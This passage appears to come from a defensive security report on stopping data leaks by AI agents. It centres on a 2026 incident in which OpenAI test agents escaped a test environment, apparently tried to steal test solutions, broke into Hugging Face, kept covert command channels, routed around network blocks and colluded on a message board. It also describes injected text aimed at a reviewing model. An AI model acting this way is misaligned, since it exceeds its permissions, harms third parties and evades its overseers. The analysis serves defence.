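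An attacker can also try to mislead the model that reviews sessions in the second stage. A ticket that contains an instruction for the support agent may also contain text meant for the reviewing model, such as a claim that the security team has approved the export. The reviewing model should therefore get its evidence of authorisation from the company's own records, which the person who wrote the ticket can't edit.

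## Recording, detecting and stopping a leak in time

A correct alarm can still come too late to protect anyone's data. Four things have to happen before a security team can stop a leak, and any of them can fail or take too long. In case 2, they might look like this:

| Moment | Example in case 2 |
|---|---|
| Recorded | The sensor stores curl's connection to the unfamiliar host |
| Alerted | A rule matches the connection and sends a message to the security team |
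| Understood | An analyst works out that the file curl is sending contains customer records |
| Stopped | The analyst cuts off the pod's network access |

To reconstruct the leak a month later, an investigator mainly needs it to have been recorded. Keeping the records from leaking takes all four steps, unless something blocks the connection automatically.

How to stop a leak also depends on the case. Cutting off the pod stops the leak in case 2, but not in case 3, where the thief uses the credentials on another machine. In case 3, the company has to make AWS refuse the credentials, for example by changing the role's policy.

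### Delivery times

According to AWS's *Working with CloudTrail log files*, CloudTrail delivers logs in about five minutes on average, but AWS does not guarantee this time. The delivery interval is the same for all customers and they can't change it, according to an answer on AWS re:Post, the company's question-and-answer forum. If a trail's storage bucket is unreachable, CloudTrail keeps trying to deliver the files for 30 days, so a mistake in the bucket's settings could delay a record by weeks.

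The alert comes even later. Tracebit, a security company, says it processes events within seconds of receiving them, and that most of the delay comes from CloudTrail's delivery to storage. On a 2024 help page, Panther, which sells security monitoring, answered a question about a gap of about 15 minutes between an event and its alert, but it had no way to shorten CloudTrail's part of the delay.

Falco and Tetragon check events on the machine where they occur, so a rule can trigger an alert while the program is still running, without waiting for a log file. How soon someone reads the alert then depends on how the company forwards it and who is on duty.

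GuardDuty sends notifications of new findings in near real time, according to AWS's *Processing GuardDuty findings with Amazon EventBridge*, and within five minutes, according to a 2024 AWS support page. AWS counts from when GuardDuty generates the finding, so the time since the suspicious action is longer.

GuardDuty can take much longer to report repeated activity, because it can add new events to an existing finding and by default sends notifications of these updates only every six hours. Customers can shorten this interval to one hour or 15 minutes. With the default setting, GuardDuty could report a harmless event at 09:00 straight away, then add a leak at 09:31 to the same finding and not send a notification until the afternoon.

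### A leak that lasts 30 seconds

Suppose the new program in case 2 sends out each record as soon as the agent has read it, at ten records a second, so that all 300 are gone in 30 seconds. The number of records lost is ten times the delay in seconds, up to the size of the leak. The table compares this with a leak of 30,000 records at the same speed, which takes 50 minutes. The delays are assumptions, except for CloudTrail's five minutes.

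| Response | Delay | Lost out of 300 | Lost out of 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The kernel blocks the connection | None | 0 | 0 |
| A program cuts off the pod after a runtime alert | 5 seconds | 50 | 50 |
| A program reacts as soon as CloudTrail delivers the reads | 5 minutes | 300 | 3,000 |
| An analyst reacts to a runtime alert | 10 minutes | 300 | 6,000 |
| An analyst takes 10 minutes over an alert that arrives after 15 | 25 minutes | 300 | 15,000 |

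CloudTrail's average delay is ten times as long as the smaller leak lasts. A faster alert wouldn't help much if a person had to respond to it, because nobody can open an alert, find the right trace and make a decision in 30 seconds. Only a block or an automatic response within seconds can save any of the 300 records. If the program first collected them in one file, as in the earlier example with curl, it could send them all in half a second, and even a five-second response would be too slow.

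An automatic response also acts on false alarms. If a detector wrongly flagged 100 sessions a day, the response would cut off 100 harmless sessions, some of them in the middle of helping a customer.

Alerts are much more useful against long leaks. Half of the 30,000 records are still safe after 25 minutes. If an attacker takes ten customers' details a day in one extra email, a company that notices the first email the next morning can protect 290 of the 300 customers. But a leak this slow is also the hardest to notice. Fast leaks are easy to notice but may be over before anyone can respond.

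Defenders have more time when intruders need several steps to reach the data, though sometimes not much. In the AWS intrusion of November 2025, the intruders had administrator rights after eight minutes, so a log file that arrived after five minutes would have left defenders three minutes to stop them before that point.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran the test without some of its usual safeguards. The agents got out of the test environment and searched for material about the test. Hugging Face believes they were trying to steal the solutions.

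OpenAI also let outside researchers study the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring program worked. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an improvised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

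The agents got in through the malicious dataset described earlier. On Saturday 11 July, one of Hugging Face's data-processing pods opened it and returned secrets, such as access tokens, through the platform's normal interface for viewing data. Later that day, the agents got a pod to run their commands.

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents kept control through a script in the pod that fetched new commands from a public Hugging Face dataset every five seconds, ran them and uploaded the results to the same dataset. They did not need to connect to the pod directly, and all of this traffic went to a service that a Hugging Face pod could be expected to use.

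The attack combined features of all three versions of the support agent's leak. The first secrets leaked through an ordinary output, as in case 1. A new program then ran in the pod, as in case 2, although it avoided unfamiliar hosts by using Hugging Face's own service. The agents also used stolen credentials from machines elsewhere, as in case 3.

The next table shows how much time the defenders had. The times are in UTC, and all but two come from OpenAI. The time of the administrator access comes from *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of Hugging Face's own report by the technology company noze, and the time of the last action comes from Hugging Face.

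| Time | Event | Time since the first disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 11 July, 04:38 | A pod returns its secrets | 0 |
| 11 July, 05:04 | An agent posts stolen credentials on the message board | 26 minutes |
| 11 July, 16:07 | The agents run their first command in a pod | 11.5 hours |
| 11 July, 22:43 | A stolen credential gives them administrator access to several clusters | 18 hours |
| 13 July, 00:50 | They download private source code | 44 hours |
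| 13 July, 14:14 | Last recovered action | 57.5 hours |

Stopping the first credentials from spreading would have been very hard, because a responder would have had only 26 minutes on a Saturday morning. But the agents gained administrator access six and a half hours after the first command, and downloaded the source code another 26 hours later. A ten-minute response would have been fast enough to prevent most of the damage, though it would be too slow to stop a 30-second leak.

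According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's software uses a language model to separate real signals from the daily noise in its security data, and a combination of several signals revealed the intrusion. The disclosure, published on Thursday 16 July, dates the detection to "earlier this week", which suggests Monday 13 July, about two days after a pod first returned its secrets.

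Hugging Face had warnings before then. According to noze, several of Hugging Face's systems, including runtime monitoring, produced signals during the attack, but the company's software did not raise the severity of the alerts as it should have, and nobody connected the signals in time. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week, a good fit for the problem because most of the attack took place over a weekend.

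The volume of activity made the signals harder to interpret. Fortune (2026) reported that most of the agents' actions failed. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, said that the agents made every destructive request to the cloud in a mode that only simulates the action. A rule that detected only actual deletions would therefore never have produced an alert.

Hugging Face reports that the agents accessed no customer content except five datasets that appear to be connected to the tests. The agents also read records of searches. OpenAI adds that the agents ran code on 41 of the machines or pods that process datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

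### Which records held the evidence

Hugging Face published its technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the timeline's summary, which explains where the evidence came from. Hugging Face recovered 17,613 actions, according to its animated replay of the attack, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*.

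Many of these actions are known from logs recovered outside the company. The agents had taken over a code-testing machine hosted by a third party and used it as their base. Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from that machine while fighting off the intrusion, and its investigators matched the commands in those logs to the platform's own records.

No single record was enough for the whole reconstruction:

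| Record | What it contributed | Where it was |
|---|---|---|
| Logs of the interface, the processing machines and a pod | Events to match with the agents' commands | Hugging Face |
| Network flow logs | Evidence that nobody copied an internal database in bulk | Hugging Face |
| The agents' logs | Commands and encoded data | The outside machine |
| Public datasets used as drop boxes | Tools, command output and stolen files | Hugging Face's public site |
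| Model transcripts and the message board | The agents' reasoning and how they worked together | OpenAI |

Part of the attack took place on other companies' machines, where a sensor in Hugging Face's pods could not have recorded it. According to the daily figures in noze's account, the agents carried out 4,914 actions, 28% of the total, on 9 and 10 July, before the first confirmed disclosure from a production pod.

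The company was also lucky to get the outside logs. If the agents had deleted them, or used a machine that Hugging Face couldn't reach, investigators would have had to infer many of the commands from their effects. A company whose support agent leaks records may have to do the same, because it has no right to search the computer that received them.

Outsiders also held some evidence. SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, an article contributed by a security company, reports that automated monitoring found two public repositories that the agents had used for storage. The researchers listed 544 files and other objects and retrieved 510. The uploads covered less than nine hours of an attack that lasted about 108 hours, but they included the agents' tools and stolen files with most of the contents intact. A victim can't count on outsiders finding such evidence, because most intruders don't leave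 their working files on a public website.

Some of the recorded evidence was unreadable at first because the agents had split up, compressed and encrypted the data they sent. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, and investigators recovered four times as many once they had reproduced the encryption key. A search for a known password could have found nothing even though the password was in the log.

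Hugging Face used language models to decode the data and reconstruct the timeline, which it says took hours instead of days. The commercial models it tried first blocked its requests because their safety filters didn't distinguish an investigator's requests from an attacker's. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open model that it ran on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials inside the company. Other security teams would be wise to test a model like this before an incident.

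The speed is impressive, but Hugging Face doesn't give an error rate for the reconstruction. Wijk and colleagues had a similar difficulty. They had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Their data also lacked some of the relevant activity.

Hugging Face could not tell from its own records whose agents were responsible, and on 16 July it still did not know which model had driven the attack. The link came from Hugging Face credentials that OpenAI found on 20 July while investigating a separate alert. OpenAI asked for them to be revoked, but Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that Hugging Face had already revoked them. The two companies then compared their findings and realised that they were probably investigating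 the same incident.

### OpenAI's earlier warnings

OpenAI had several chances to discover the agents' behaviour before the breach. The agents shared a package server, and they had learned to leave messages for one another on it. They had also found ways to reach the internet through it. OpenAI's technical report describes these warnings:

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
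| About 26 May | A team saw an agent use the message board, and saw forbidden internet access | The report describes no response |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool reported a scan of the internal network, which responders traced to the test and the message board | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test |
| 5 July | After the package server failed, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it | Staff took it offline, revoked credentials and made repairs |

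Tests of this kind resumed on 7 July. The agents reached the internet again the next day and broke into Hugging Face on 11 July.

The alert of 27 June is the most telling of these warnings. The monitoring tool worked, and responders identified both the message board and the test behind the scan. They also knew that the agents were using the package server to reach other parts of the network. The breach was still two weeks away, but they decided that the test could continue. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response still did not recognise the significance of the message board in early July, so the responders' findings apparently did not reach them.

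That judgement probably looked more reasonable then than it does now, because the test was meant to have agents attack software and a network scan may have looked like part of the job. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response.

An incident on 19 July shows how much can happen between an alert and a response. OpenAI's agents were now attacking the company's own systems:

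- 12:03: The monitoring tool raises an alert about unusual requests by roles that belong to the package server.
- 14:43: The agents use stolen credentials to read 956 secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors.
- 17:37: Responders begin stopping the tests.

The company began responding five hours and 34 minutes after the alert, which was too late. Its logs and alert came early enough in this case, because stopping the agents within two and a half hours would have protected all 956 secrets.

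### Missing records and unheeded alerts

After an incident, a company may conclude that it needs more monitoring. This is the right answer only if the evidence was missing. The Hugging Face intrusion involved at least four different problems, with different remedies:

- *Missing records.* Hugging Face had no logs of its own from the outside machine. A company can fill some gaps of this kind, for instance by turning on data events, but it can't install a sensor on someone else's computer.
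- *Records without an alert.* OpenAI had kept the agents' written reasoning but mostly did not monitor it in research work. It needed software to check text that it already had.
- *Alerts that nobody combined.* Hugging Face's systems produced signals that together revealed the attack, but the company had to connect them sooner and give the result a higher severity.
- *An alert without a decision to stop.* OpenAI's responders investigated the network scan and let the test go on. Another sensor would have given them more evidence, but they also needed a clear rule about when to stop.

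More monitoring can even make the last two problems worse, because each new sensor adds alerts to the same queue.

OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring of the agents' chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. The company claims that its current system would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, but nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed this. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside the scope of their work.

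The timing is at least plausible, because the agents had internet access from 8 July, three days before the breach, and discussed their plans openly in the transcripts. However, showing that a monitor catches an attack is much easier when the details of the attack are already known. OpenAI gives no false-alarm rate, so it's hard to judge how seriously its staff would have taken the page.

Even a timely page would have helped only if people had acted on it. Under a new OpenAI rule, the teams it pages are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the default on 27 June, when the test continued unless someone found a reason to stop it. The rule may well be a bigger improvement than the monitor.

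The company's targets are still too slow to stop a short leak. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, and staff then have up to 30 minutes to decide. In that hour, a program sending ten records a second could send 36,000.

### Preventive limits

Because people can't respond in seconds, a company has to decide in advance what its agents may do. The table shows some limits it could place on the support agent:

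| Limit | What it helps to stop | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Connections only to approved destinations | Case 2 | The agent can't open a new website, even for a good reason |
| Credentials that cover one customer's record per ticket | Much of case 1 | Tickets that involve several customers need another process |
| Credentials that work only from the company's network | Most of case 3 | Legitimate requests fail when the network changes |
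| Approval before a risky reply | Case 1 | Staff spend time on reviews and customers wait |
| A cap on reads per minute | None completely, but it slows large leaks | Bulk jobs take much longer |

The cap gives alerts more time to work. Suppose the agent has to fetch records through a separate program that allows 20 a minute, about seven times the agent's average rate. A leak of 300 records then takes 15 minutes instead of 30 seconds. If an automated response stopped the leak as soon as CloudTrail delivered the log entries for the first reads, after about five minutes, 200 of the 300 records would still be safe. But the engineer who wants the agent to check 40,000 postal addresses would have to wait more than 33 hours or ask for an exception.

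Approval, by contrast, lets the agent read what it needs but holds the result before it is sent. In case 1, nobody outside has the 300 records until the agent sends its reply, so an alert that takes ten minutes is early enough if the reply is held until then.

Approving every reply would take a person more than eight hours a day if the agent answered 1,000 tickets daily and each review took 30 seconds. Reviewers who approve nearly every reply may also stop reading them carefully. If the company held for review only replies that drew on more than one customer's records, and these were 2% of the total, the reviews would take ten minutes a day. The software would have to track which records went into each reply, and this check would miss a reply that sent one customer's record to the wrong person.

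A second model can do some of the reviewing. OpenAI's Codex has a mode in which another model checks, before they run, any tool calls that need extra permissions, and can block a risky call or ask the user. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments on records of the Hugging Face attack, the reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each session tested. This is promising, but OpenAI doesn't report how often the model would have interrupted legitimate work, and one missed action can be enough for a leak.

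Narrow permissions limited some of the damage at Hugging Face. One agent obtained temporary credentials for a production machine and tried to use them to read the cluster's secrets, but the cluster denied the request. Other agents got much further with a credential for a shared service. According to noze, a configuration error had given that service full administrator rights, so one stolen credential gave access to several clusters. The service presumably didn't need those rights, so they would be easier to remove than permissions that an agent uses every day.

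An agent can bypass limits on outbound traffic through an approved service that has wider network access. On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent's direct attempt to reach the internet. The agent then went through the package server, which it was allowed to use. A company therefore has to check where its approved services can connect. The blocked attempt could also have served as a warning, since it came more than a day before the breach.

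OpenAI had made the package server available because many tasks require software that isn't in the container. It describes its original controls as a balance between security and usefulness. After the attack, it first blocked all outbound traffic from these environments and later removed the package server from them. It now allows outside access only to a small set of destinations, and some research work needs case-by-case approval.

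Restrictions can also provoke the behaviour they are meant to prevent. On 8 May, OpenAI accidentally gave an agent an impossible spreadsheet task. The task referred to files on Google Drive, but the agent had no internet access. The agent kept looking for a solution and eventually tried to break through the package server to get the files.

The same pattern appeared in the ExploitGym test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, or 22%, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI considers impossible tasks a significant factor in the attack, though the figures don't prove that they caused it. A company that blocks its support agent from a website or a record should therefore give the agent an accepted way to report that it can't finish a ticket, and have someone handle those tickets.
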